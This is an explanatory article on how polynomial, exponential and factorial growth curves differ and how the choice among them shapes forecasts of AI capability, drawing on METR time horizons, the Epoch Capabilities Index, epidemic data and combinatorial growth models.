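# Polynomial, exponential and factorial growth in forecasts of AI capability

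## How growth curves are used to forecast AI

A growth curve gives the size of a quantity at each point in time. Forecasters of AI progress usually start from measurements, such as the test results of successive models. They plot each result against the model's release date, draw a curve through the points and extend it past the last one. The measurements rule out some curves but usually leave more than one, and curves that are close together over the past can be far apart two years later.

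Forecasts made this way differ widely. *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, November 2026) quoted Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project and led the scenario *AI 2027*, as expecting an "intelligence explosion" in 2027, a runaway in which AI systems speed up the building of better AI systems. The article also described critics who take the risks of AI seriously but doubt a runaway, partly because recent gains came alongside huge increases in money and computing power that may not continue. Kokotajlo and these critics disagree partly about how to read a few charts.

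### Level, growth rate and doubling time

A quantity might start at 100 and grow by 5% a month. Its level is its size at a given moment, initially 100. Its absolute growth is the amount it gains in a period, which is 5 in the first month. Its relative growth rate is its growth per month divided by its size at the start of that month, which is 5/100, or 5% a month. After 14 months the level is 100 × 1.05¹⁴ ≈ 198, and after 28 months it is about 392. It then gains almost 20 a month, about four times as much as at the start, while its relative growth rate is still 5% a month.

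The doubling time is how long a quantity would take to double at its present relative growth rate. A quantity growing 5% a month doubles in n months, where 1.05ⁿ = 2, so n = log 2 / log 1.05, or 14.2 months. Dividing 70 by the percentage gives nearly the same answer. Growth is exponential in the exact sense when the quantity grows by the same factor in each equal period. Its doubling time is then constant, so going from 100 to 200 takes as long as going from one million to two million.

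A second quantity also starts at 100 and gains 5 in the first month, but its monthly gain stays at 5. After five months the first quantity is at 128 and the second is at 125. A little measurement noise would hide that gap, but it widens in later months.

| Month | Level, growing 5% a month | Its logarithm (base 10) | Level, gaining 5 a month | Its logarithm (base 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 2.000 | 100 | 2.000 |
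| 14 | 198 | 2.297 | 170 | 2.230 |
| 28 | 392 | 2.593 | 240 | 2.380 |

By month 28, the quantity that gains 5 a month has reached 240, so its relative growth rate has fallen to 5/240, or about 2.1% a month. Its doubling time has lengthened from 14 months to about 34.

AI forecasts often use semi-log charts, which plot logarithms like those in the table. The vertical axis is logarithmic, with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 equally spaced, so equal vertical distances represent multiplication by the same factor. The logarithm of the quantity that grows by 5% rises by about 0.30 every 14 months, so its points lie on a straight line. The logarithm of the other quantity rises by 0.23 and then by 0.15, so its line bends downwards. In general, if y = a × 2^(t/T), where T is the doubling time, then log₂ y = log₂ a + t/T, which is a straight line with slope 1/T. A steeper line means a shorter doubling time,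 and a line that bends upwards means that the relative growth rate is rising.

### What forecasters measure

The simplest measure, and the usual one for a benchmark, is the percentage of a fixed set of test tasks that a model gets right. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives an example from the company's own work. The estimated success rate of its coding agents on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. That rate can double only once more because it can't exceed 100%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that models reach the top of individual benchmarks more and more quickly, which makes it hard to compare a model from 2019 with one from 2025 on the same test.

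The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, deals with this by combining many benchmarks into one score per model. Epoch fits a statistical model in which each benchmark has a difficulty and each AI system an ability, and estimates the values that best match all the results. This puts systems on the same scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The single score hides some unevenness, since Fable 5.1 leads Astra by 167 to 164 on software engineering alone.

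Forecasters describe the trend in ECI in points a year, although a point has no everyday meaning as an hour does. The Russian technology site iXBT (2026), in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, reports a rise of 14 points a year since late 2024 on Epoch's estimate, and 16.4 since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the index. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the evaluation nonprofit METR found that Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast on Anthropic's own version since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Mother Jones noted that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in that study, so outsiders cannot check much of it. The finding means that the models gained about twice as many points a year, which would appear on a chart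 as a straight line that becomes steeper, rather than as a level that keeps doubling.

### How METR computes a time horizon

METR's best-known measurement is an AI system's time horizon, the length of task that the system completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, most of them in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. Others take eight hours or more, such as making a tool that tests trading strategies run thirty times faster. The researchers timed professionals, who had about five years' experience on average, on most of the tasks and used the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours,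 which is less than the ordinary average of 2.5 hours because a very slow attempt counts for less. The researchers had no human times for 21 tasks and estimated those lengths themselves.

Then the AI systems try. Each model, inside a program that lets it use tools, attempted each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as either a success or a failure. Models mostly succeed on short tasks and mostly fail on long ones, and a logistic regression turns that pattern into a smooth curve:

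p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here t is the human time for the task and p is the chance that the model completes it. The regression finds the h and β that make the curve best fit the model's record. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) = 1/2, so h is the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success, called the 50% time horizon. The number β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

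With natural logarithms and β = 1, the formula simplifies to p = h/(h + t). If a hypothetical model's 50% time horizon, h, is 120 minutes, its chance of success is 80% (120/150) on a 30-minute task, 50% on a two-hour task and 20% (120/600) on an eight-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore 30 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

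A second regression fits a straight line to the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date. This is the semi-log chart again, and the slope gives the doubling time. In the 2025 paper, the doubling time was 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and o3, from 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. That is a 3,300-fold increase, or between eleven and twelve doublings in about six years.

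People often misread the result. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, and the AI usually finishes them much sooner. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes that always succeeded on about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times also come from people who are new to the project. When METR tried its own internal software problems on both groups, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The chart doesn't measure how many jobs AI will replace or how likely an AI takeover is, although The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reports that optimists, pessimists and chief executives all draw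 such conclusions from it.

People disagree about how far the number applies to ordinary work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that tasks a program can mark as right or wrong are tidier than real work, and that internal figures from OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons. OpenAI's figures do point that way. They show 46% success on tasks of two to four hours and 35% on tasks of four to eight, though by then METR had credited a model released in February 2026 with a horizon of about twelve hours. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still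 growing exponentially, but that when models had to design new evaluations, METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful.

The slope of the line is more reliable than any single point on it. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the calculation with the uncertainty in the human times included. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but one plausible systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the whole line up or down on a semi-log chart without changing its slope.

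### Exact and loose uses of "exponential"

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by a constant percentage in each period, whether that percentage is large or small, although in everyday speech "exponential" means "very fast". Savings that earn 1% compound interest a year grow exponentially, even though they take about 70 years to double. A fortune that gains exactly a million dollars every day grows linearly.

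Kwa and colleagues use "exponentially" in its exact sense when they write that the time horizon grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025, doubling about every seven months. METR compared the exponential with a straight line and a hyperbola (a curve that rises to infinity at a definite date) on the models released up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better than either.

A critic quoted by Hanania in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* uses "exponential" loosely. The critic says that METR's measurements, the ECI and RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks, all show "rapid, exponential growth in recent years", and that extending such trends points to very short timelines. The word is right for METR's time horizon but wrong for the ECI as published, because a gain of 14 points every year is linear growth. Someone could defend the word by saying that each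 point represents a multiplication of some other quantity, but they would have to name that quantity. The error matters because the critic extrapolates the trends, and linear and exponential growth lead to different forecasts.

### What the choice of curve does to a forecast

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted how long the time horizon would be at the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the best model then had a horizon of about five hours, and horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year. That trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, but her median guess was 24 because recent growth looked faster. If the horizon had instead kept gaining the same number of minutes each month as during 2025, it would have reached between 11 and 12 hours. Within weeks METR measured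 Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. The interval around that measurement, from 5.3 to 66 hours, was too wide to support a firm conclusion, but Cotra concluded that she had been far too conservative.

A forecaster who chooses an exponential must still choose a doubling time. In January 2026, METR (2026) published three, each from a fit that starts in a different year, using a revised set of tasks it calls Time Horizon 1.1. The table below converts each doubling time of T days into a yearly growth factor (2 raised to the power 365/T) and applies it to the 320-minute time horizon that METR then gave for Claude Opus 4.5. These values predate March 2026, when METR corrected a mistake in its fitting.

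| Fit begins in | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 19 hours | 70 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 7 times | 37 hours | 255 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 93 hours | about 1,600 hours |

Seventy hours is less than two weeks of full-time work, while 1,600 hours is more than nine months. All three rows assume exponential growth and start from the same model. Press reports already mix up the figures. Newsroom America gives the doubling time on METR's original chart as four months, but the paper behind the chart gives seven.

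Moving the start of the fit from 2019 to 2024 cuts the doubling time by more than half. If the growth were exactly exponential, every stretch of the curve would have the same doubling time, and the fits would differ only because of noise. METR gives an interval of 107 to 161 days for the 131-day figure and none for the 89-day one. The fit from 2019 also uses the older set of tasks for its earliest points, because METR did not retest the models from before 2023.

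## Polynomial, exponential and factorial growth defined and compared

Exponential growth has a constant doubling time. Polynomial growth, such as t² or t³, takes longer and longer to double, and factorial growth takes less and less time. Each kind has a formula and a one-step rule that gives the ratio of the next value to the present one.

| Kind | Formula | Factor from one step to the next | Example |
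|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | tᵏ | (1 + 1/t)ᵏ, which falls towards 1 | t³: 1, 8, 27, 64, 125 |
| Exponential | bᵗ | b, which never changes | 2ᵗ: 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 |
| Factorial | n! = 1 × 2 × 3 × ... × n | n + 1, which rises by 1 at each step | n!: 1, 2, 6, 24, 120 |

Here k and b are constants, with k > 0 and b > 1. Multiplying every value in a row by 100 changes the starting level but does not change any of the factors.

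### Polynomial growth

The cubes grow by a factor of 8 in their first step (from 1 to 8), by about 3.4 in the next, and by less than 2 from 64 to 125. From 1,000 to 1,331 the factor is only 1.33. The gains keep getting bigger (7, 19, 37, 61), but each is a smaller share of the cube it is added to.

The relative growth rate of a quantity is its gain per unit of time divided by its current size. Over a short time h, t² grows to (t + h)², which is t² + 2th + h². The gain per unit of time is therefore 2t + h, which approaches 2t as h approaches zero. Dividing by t² gives a relative growth rate of 2/t. The same steps give k/t for tᵏ. For example, a quantity that grows as t³ has a relative growth rate of 30% per unit of time at t = 10, 3% at t = 100 and 0.3% at t = 1,000.

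The formula counts t from the moment when the level was zero, which may be well before the first measurement. For example, the quantity that starts at 100 and gains 5 a month has a level of 100 + 5m after m months. This equals 5 × (m + 20), so the quantity grows as if it had started from zero 20 months earlier. At month 28, t is therefore 48 and the relative growth rate is 1/48, the 2.1% a month found above.

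A quantity growing at a constant relative rate g has a doubling time of ln 2 / g, where ln 2, the natural logarithm of 2, is about 0.693. The relative growth rate of tᵏ is k/t, so its doubling time at its current rate is 0.693 × t / k, which rises in proportion to t. For t², this is 3.5 steps at t = 10 and 6.9 steps at t = 20. The actual doubling takes somewhat longer because the relative growth rate keeps falling. For example, t² is 100 at t = 10 and reaches 200 at t = 14.1, after 4.1 steps.

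When measurements come at equal intervals and k is a whole number, polynomial growth can be tested exactly by taking the differences between neighbouring values, then the differences between those differences, and so on. If the growth is polynomial, the differences are all the same after k rounds.

| | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes | 1 | 8 | 27 | 64 | 125 | 216 |
| First differences | 7 | 19 | 37 | 61 | 91 | |
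| Second differences | 12 | 18 | 24 | 30 | | |
| Third differences | 6 | 6 | 6 | | | |

The test also works for a sum of powers such as 2t² + 2t + 1, and the highest power determines how many rounds it takes. Repeatedly subtracting each term from the next in the doubling sequence 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 gives 2, 4, 8 and 16, then 2, 4 and 8, and never reaches a constant row.

Polynomial growth often comes from a process that can expand only at its edge. Suppose people live on a square grid and in each period every infected person infects their four nearest neighbours. Starting from one case, the totals are 1, 5, 13, 25 and 41. The first differences are 4, 8, 12 and 16, and the second differences are all 4, so the total grows as the square of time. People in the middle of the infected area are still infectious, but everyone around them has already caught the disease.

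### Exponential growth

If the same people mixed at random, and each infected person infected one new person per period, the total would double every period: 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. People infected earlier would keep infecting others at the same rate as the newly infected, so the number of new infections would stay proportional to the total until uninfected people became scarce.

Growth is exponential if dividing each value by the previous one always gives the same number, b. The doubling time, ln 2 / ln b, is then constant.

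A growth rate of 10% a month can mean two things. It can mean that a quantity ends the month at 1.1 times its starting level, or that it grows at that rate at every instant, with each small gain immediately starting to produce gains of its own. The second meaning is called continuous compounding. Splitting the month into two periods of 5% growth gives a factor of 1.05² = 1.1025. Thirty equal periods give 1.1050, and ever shorter periods approach e^0.1, or about 1.1052, where e is about 2.718. The two meanings are almost the same at 10% a month, but at 100% the first gives a factor of 2 and continuous compounding gives 2.718.

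If a quantity grows by a factor of b each month, its continuously compounded monthly growth rate is ln b. A quantity that doubles every month grows by 100% a month in the ordinary sense, which is equivalent to a continuously compounded rate of 69.3% a month.

### Factorial growth and Stirling's formula

For the infection to grow factorially, each infected person would have to infect one new person in the first period, two in the second and three in the third. Starting from one infected person, the total would be multiplied by 2, then 3, then 4, giving 2, 6 and 24. Exponential growth speeds up only because more people are infected, each infecting others at a constant rate, while in factorial growth the number each person infects also rises by one each period.

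Dividing each factorial by the one before it gives 2, 3, 4, 5 and so on. Growth counts as factorial here if the ratios between successive values rise in equal steps, whatever the size of the step or the first ratio. A quantity that grows by factors of 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 therefore qualifies.

Factorials soon become too large to handle directly, so mathematicians approximate them with Stirling's formula. It starts from the fact that logarithms turn multiplication into addition:

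ln n! = ln 1 + ln 2 + ln 3 + ... + ln n

If each term is drawn as a bar one unit wide, the bars cover nearly the same area as the region under the smooth curve ln x between 1 and n. That area is n ln n − n + 1. For large n the final 1 hardly matters, and undoing the logarithm leaves

n! ≈ (n/e)ⁿ

The fuller version multiplies (n/e)ⁿ by √(2πn) to correct for the small gaps between the bars and the curve. At n = 10, (10/2.718)¹⁰ is about 454,000 and √(20π) is about 7.93, so the estimate is about 3,599,000, less than 1% below the true value of 10!, which is 3,628,800.

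The factorial n! is roughly (n/e)ⁿ. An exponential raises a fixed base to the power n, but the base n/e rises with n, from 3.7 at n = 10 to 37 at n = 100, and eventually exceeds any fixed base. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord defines super-exponential growth as growth that eventually overtakes every exponential, which includes factorial growth. Factorial growth is a mild form of super-exponential growth, since double-exponential growth is faster than it and some curves go to infinity by a definite date.

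Stirling's formula also gives the doubling time. When n is large, adding 1 to n adds about ln n to n ln n − n, so the relative growth rate, continuously compounded, is about ln n per step. The doubling time is then about 0.693/ln n. Logarithms rise slowly, so this doubling time shrinks slowly:

| Doubling time, in steps | At 10 | At 100 | At 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| t³ | 2.3 | 23 | 231 |
| 2ᵗ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
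| n! | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

Between step 10 and step 1,000, the doubling time of t³ becomes a hundred times longer, while that of n! falls only to a third of what it was. (A doubling time shorter than one step assumes a smooth curve drawn through the factorials.)

### The long run and the short run

At n = 5, n³ is the largest of the three quantities below and 2ⁿ is the smallest. By n = 20, n³ is the smallest by a wide margin.

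| n | n³ | 2ⁿ | n! |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 125 | 32 | 120 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,024 | 3,628,800 |
| 20 | 8,000 | 1,048,576 | about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ |

Each step from n to n + 1 multiplies 2ⁿ by 2 and n³ by (1 + 1/n)³. The second factor drops below 2 at n = 4, so from there on 2ⁿ grows by the larger factor at every step. It is still smaller than n³ at n = 9, at 512 against 729, but passes it at n = 10, at 1,024 against 1,000, and stays larger from then on.

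An exponential takes longer to overtake a higher power of n. Each time n increases by 1, n¹⁰ grows by a factor of (1 + 1/n)¹⁰, which first drops below 2 at n = 14. By then n¹⁰ is far ahead of 2ⁿ. At n = 20 it is still almost ten million times as large, and 2ⁿ doesn't pass it until n = 59. The same argument works for every power k, because (1 + 1/n)ᵏ falls towards 1 as n grows, while the exponential's base, b, stays above 1.

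Factorials overtake exponentials in much the same way. The factorial n! falls further behind 10ⁿ while it is being multiplied by numbers below 10, and at n = 10 it is about 2,800 times smaller. It is then multiplied by 11, 12, 13 and so on, while 10ⁿ is still multiplied by 10 at each step, and it moves ahead at n = 25. Stirling's short formula puts the crossover at roughly n = 27, where n/e reaches 10. The factorial does not overtake 100ⁿ until n = 269.

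The kind of growth determines which quantity is larger in the long run. Constants such as the starting level, the power k and the base b determine which is larger in the short run, and how long the short run lasts. A quantity growing 1% a month is exponential and must eventually pass n³, but 1.01ⁿ permanently exceeds n³ only from n = 2,339, which is 195 years in monthly steps. A forecaster looking two years ahead would get the order of those two quantities wrong by assuming that an exponential is always larger.

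Mathematicians classify growth by its behaviour as time goes to infinity, but Ord also cautions that a real process may stop following its formula well before that behaviour appears.

### Testing real measurements

The difference test fails with even small measurement errors. Suppose someone measures the fourth cube as 65 instead of 64, an error of 1.6%. The third differences of the first seven cubes, which should all be 6, become 7, 3, 9 and 5. Repeated subtraction shrinks the values but enlarges the error, which by the third round reaches 3, half the correct difference.

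It is more reliable to transform the measurements so that the suspected curve becomes a straight line. Logarithms straighten an exponential, as on a semi-log chart. Square roots straighten t², and cube roots straighten t³. If the power is unknown or isn't a whole number, plotting the logarithm of the level against the logarithm of time gives a straight line whose slope is the power, k. For factorial growth, the ratios of successive measurements should lie on a rising straight line.

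In *The Western Africa Ebola Virus Disease Epidemic*, Chowell, Viboud and colleagues (2015) took logarithms and square roots of cumulative case counts from Guinea, Sierra Leone and Liberia, using weekly World Health Organization figures for 2014. They kept the districts with at least 100 cases and looked at growth over at least three generations of the disease, about 15 days each. For whole countries, the logarithms lay close to a straight line for months at a time, so growth was roughly exponential. Within districts, the logarithms bent downwards early on, and linear or quadratic growth fitted better.

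Both results came from the same epidemic. Part of the reason, according to the study, is that national totals included a growing number of infected districts. If one new district joins in each period and every district's total grows as 1, 4, 9, 16, the national total is 1, 5, 14, 30, which grows cubically. For the national total to grow exactly exponentially, the number of infected districts would have to keep multiplying. But a cubic and an exponential can look much alike over a few months of noisy counts.

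The researchers favour the explanation that local growth was slow because people mostly infected those close to them, as on the square grid. Changes in behaviour and control measures could also have slowed the spread. But in Guéckédou, the district in Guinea where the outbreak began, growth was already slower than exponential before any control measures started. The study relied on case reports, which can arrive late, and did not fit a transmission model that could separate the two causes. In an earlier epidemic, most modellers expected AIDS cases in the United States to grow exponentially in the 1980s, but the cumulative number grew as the cube of time.

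Another check is to list how long each doubling took. *GrowthPredict*, a software toolbox and primer for fitting and forecasting growth curves, computes these times and their uncertainty. For t², starting at t = 10, the first three doublings take 4.1, 5.9 and 8.3 steps. For an exponential, all three would take the same time. But each doubling spans a lot of data, so a short record may contain only two or three.

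A polynomial can come close to an exponential. *Is it growing exponentially fast?* (Chowell and Viboud, 2016) simulates an epidemic in which the number of new cases a day is proportional to the 0.96th power of the number of cases so far. If the power were 1, growth would be exactly exponential. Without the random variation added in the simulation, one initial case becomes (1 + 0.016t)²⁵ cases after t days, which is polynomial growth of degree 25. Its relative growth rate starts at 40% a day and falls only to 32% by day 15.

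An exponential that agrees with this formula on day 0 and day 15 gives 36 cases on day 10, where the formula gives 41. Chance variation in a small outbreak could easily hide that gap. On day 30 the exponential gives about 47,000 cases, where the formula gives about 18,000. Chowell and Viboud made a fuller comparison with 500 simulated outbreaks. They fitted an exponential to the first three five-day generations of each outbreak and forecast the next three. The forecasts soon diverged from the simulated outbreaks, although the true growth was only slightly slower than exponential. They also point out that a few early observations may not be enough to distinguish the two kinds of growth.

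### Growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% a month

Suppose a measure of capability starts at 1 and grows by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second and 30% in the third, with the monthly figure continuing to rise by ten percentage points. After three months it stands at

1.1 × 1.2 × 1.3 = 1.716

After three months, a second measure that grows by a steady 20% a month reaches 1.2³ = 1.728. The accelerating measure is slightly lower, even though both sets of monthly percentages add up to 60, because the product of factors with a given sum is largest when the factors are equal. For example, 1.1 × 1.3 is 1.43, but 1.2 × 1.2 is 1.44. Someone who compared only the levels at month three would see a difference of 0.7% and might well conclude that the two measures were growing in the same way.

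The monthly factors tell them apart. For the steady measure they are 1.2, 1.2 and 1.2, so its growth is exponential. For the other they are 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, which rise in equal steps, so its growth is factorial. One can write the product as an actual factorial. Since 1.1 is 11/10, 1.2 is 12/10 and so on, the level after n months is

(11 × 12 × 13 × ... × (10 + n)) / 10ⁿ = (10 + n)! / (10! × 10ⁿ)

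This is a factorial that starts from its eleventh factor, with each factor divided by 10. At n = 12 it equals 22! / (10! × 10¹²), or about 310, while the steady measure has reached 8.9. By then the accelerating measure is growing 120% a month, and its doubling time has fallen from 7.3 months at the first month's rate to 0.88 months. Its first doubling took about 3.5 months, its second 1.8 and its third 1.4.

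Ord uses the same percentages in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, but writes that the measure would grow as e^(0.05t²) if the pattern continued. At month 12 that is e^7.2, or about 1,340, which is more than four times the product.

| Month | Growth in that month | Product of the monthly factors | Steady 20% | e^(0.05t²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.10 | 1.20 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 20% | 1.32 | 1.44 | 1.22 |
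| 3 | 30% | 1.716 | 1.728 | 1.568 |
| 6 | 60% | 5.77 | 2.99 | 6.05 |
| 9 | 90% | 33.5 | 5.16 | 57.4 |
| 12 | 120% | 310 | 8.92 | 1,340 |

The gap arises because a percentage growth rate can mean two things. In the product, the monthly multiplier rises in equal steps (1.1, 1.2, 1.3), while in Ord's formula the continuously compounded rate rises linearly. The relative growth rate of e^(0.05t²) is 0.1t, or 10% a month at the end of the first month, 20% at the end of the second and 120% at the end of the twelfth. A continuously compounded rate of 120%, held for a month, multiplies the level by e^1.2 = 3.32, whereas ordinary growth of 120% multiplies it by 2.2.

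Ord's rate also climbs smoothly from zero, which partly offsets the effect of continuous compounding. The rate averages 5% during the first month, and his curve stays below the product until some time after month three. If the continuously compounded rate were instead 10% for the whole of the first month, 20% for the whole of the second and so on, the level at month 12 would be e^7.8, or about 2,440. Continuous compounding therefore raises the month-12 level from 310 to 2,440, and the smooth climb lowers it to 1,340.

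Both versions are valid. If "10% growth" means that this month's figure is 1.1 times last month's, as it usually does, the product is the right continuation. Its monthly multiplier rises by a fixed amount each month, while the multiplier in Ord's curve is itself multiplied by e^0.1, or about 1.105. Ord's curve is therefore a faster kind of growth, reaching about 3.2 trillion after 24 months, compared with 81 million for the product. Both curves are super-exponential but finite in every month. Ord gave the example to show that rising growth rates alone do not mean a curve will reach infinity at a definite date.

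Three months of figures do not even establish that growth is super-exponential. Four levels are known, counting the start: 1, 1.1, 1.32 and 1.716. A cubic polynomial passes exactly through all four:

1 + 0.1 × n + 0.12 × n(n − 1)/2 + 0.056 × n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6

The cubic through the same four levels grows by 10%, 20% and 30% in the first three months, exactly as observed. The relative growth rate of a polynomial with several terms can rise like this for a while, before the highest power dominates and the rate starts to fall. Here monthly growth peaks at 39% in the fifth month and falls to 25% by the twelfth, when the level is about 22. The factorial continuation has reached 310 by then. The two first differ in the fourth month, when the factorial grows by 40% and the cubic by 36.6%, so telling them apart at that point would require measuring growth to within a percentage point or two.

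## Why a growing number of combinations is not growing capability

A factorial is the number of orders in which someone can arrange a set of things. Someone with three tools has three choices for which to use first, two for the next and one for the last, which makes 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 orders. A fourth tool can go into any of four places in each of those six orders, so the count rises to 24. With n tools there are n! orders.

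Other counts grow more slowly. Each of n tools can pair with n − 1 others, but multiplying n by n − 1 counts every pair twice, so there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or roughly n²/2, which is polynomial growth. The number of subsets (selections of any size, including none) is 2ⁿ, because each tool is either included or left out. Adding one tool doubles this number, so it grows exponentially.

| Tools | Pairs | Subsets | Orderings |
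|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| 10 | 45 | 1,024 | 3,628,800 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,048,576 | about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ |
| 40 | 780 | about 1.1 × 10¹² | about 8.2 × 10⁴⁷ |

### The argument from combinations

One argument for explosive AI progress starts from these counts:

1. An AI system has n abilities, and n keeps rising.
2. Each new ability can combine with all the old ones, so the number of combinations rises much faster than n.
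3. At least a fixed share of the combinations are useful.
4. The system, or the people using it, can find the useful ones and make them work.
5. What the system can do grows in proportion to the number of useful combinations.

Capability must therefore grow exponentially, or even factorially.

New things often come from combining old ones. Teng (2025), in *Innovation through Recombination*, measured this in patented anti-allergic drugs, using functional groups (the standard chemical units that govern a molecule's properties) as the ingredients. Of the new drugs from 1990 to 2010, 79% recombined functional groups that earlier drugs had used, and only 13% introduced a new one.

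The table above shows how combinations grow with the number of tools, but not how fast they grow over time. If a system gains one ability a month, the number of subsets of its abilities doubles every month. If each new ability takes twice as long to arrive as the one before, the number of subsets grows only about linearly with time. The argument depends on abilities continuing to arrive at a reasonable pace, which counting combinations can't establish.

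The assumption that a fixed share of combinations are useful is much weaker, especially for orderings. Suppose a data analysis has ten steps, each of which needs the result of the one before. There are 3,628,800 ways to order the steps, but only one works. Adding an eleventh step to the chain raises the number of orders to 39,916,800, and still only one works. The useful share falls by a factor of eleven, which cancels the growth in the count.

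Capability also does not grow in proportion to the number of combinations. A system with 21 skills has twice as many subsets of skills as a system with 20, but if the extra skill is counting syllables, that does not make it twice as capable. A system that can translate French and summarise contracts can also summarise French contracts. This adds a combination, but it gives little to a user who could already run the two steps one after the other. Teng's drugs also differed in value. Among those that entered clinical trials, drugs with a new functional group drew a larger stock-market response and more patent citations than recombinations did.

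*A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History* (Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues, 2018) shows what happens if one grants all the premises. It tries to explain why incomes stayed low for thousands of years before the Industrial Revolution. In the model, people make new goods by modifying one existing good or combining up to four, and each attempt has a fixed chance of success, lower for larger combinations. With values chosen to fit the history of world output, an economy with 50 types of goods gains about 0.28 new types per period. An economy with 100 types gains about 4.4, nearly sixteen times as many, because the number of ways to choose four goods grows roughly as the fourth power of the number of types available. The model therefore produces a long period of little growth followed by a sudden takeoff.

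Koppl and colleagues' model produces a takeoff because it assumes that the chance of success stays fixed however many goods there are, that failed attempts use no resources, and that economic output is directly proportional to the number of types of goods. Anyone who applies the same reasoning to AI has to show that these assumptions hold for AI. They are doubtful even for the economy. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an article on the economics of innovation, points out that income per person has grown at a remarkably steady rate for the past hundred years.

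If AI capability followed the number of orderings, and new abilities arrived steadily, measurements would show factorial growth. No one appears to have published a factorial fit to any series of AI capability measurements. Writers who consider super-exponential progress usually propose another mechanism. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), for example, describes AI systems improving AI, which could produce hyperbolic growth. The lack of a factorial fit is only weak evidence against factorial growth, because few people seem to have looked for one and a short series could hardly confirm it.

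### Weitzman's limit: testing the combinations

Weitzman's *Recombinant Growth* (1998) models new ideas as crosses between old ones, much as an agricultural research station breeds new plants by cross-pollinating existing varieties. It concludes that growth is ultimately limited more by people's capacity to process ideas into usable form than by the supply of possible ideas.

*Taking a stab at some psychohistory* illustrates this with an economy that starts with 100 ideas and tests every pair. There are 4,950 pairs. If 1% of them work, the economy gains 49 ideas (rounding down) and has 149. Those make 11,026 pairs, of which 6,076 are new. Testing the new pairs adds 61 ideas, for a total of 210. By the fifth period there are 1.6 million untested pairs, and by the sixth there are 153 million.

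Now suppose each test costs $1 million. The United States produced about $21 trillion in 2020, so it could have paid for 21 million tests that year if it had spent money on nothing else. It could have tested all the pairs of the fifth period with less than a tenth of its output, but only about one in seven of the pairs in the sixth. From then on,

new ideas per year = share that work × tests the economy can afford

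which is 1% of 21 million, or 210,000. If there were 153 billion untested pairs instead of 153 million, the answer would still be 210,000. The number of ideas now grows only as fast as the budget for testing them. If new ideas raise income and people spend a constant share of income on tests, that growth is exponential, however quickly the pile of untested pairs grows.

An AI system's budget might be computing time, laboratory work or the time people spend checking its output. These limits differ a lot between fields. A computer can check a formal proof quickly, while a new drug must go through years of clinical trials.

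Weitzman's result depends on how the share of successful combinations changes. According to the article, growth in his model can stop if ideas become harder to combine, and can become infinite if they become easier to combine. A better search method could raise the share by skipping hopeless combinations. The article quotes the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who thought that useless combinations mostly never entered an inventor's mind.

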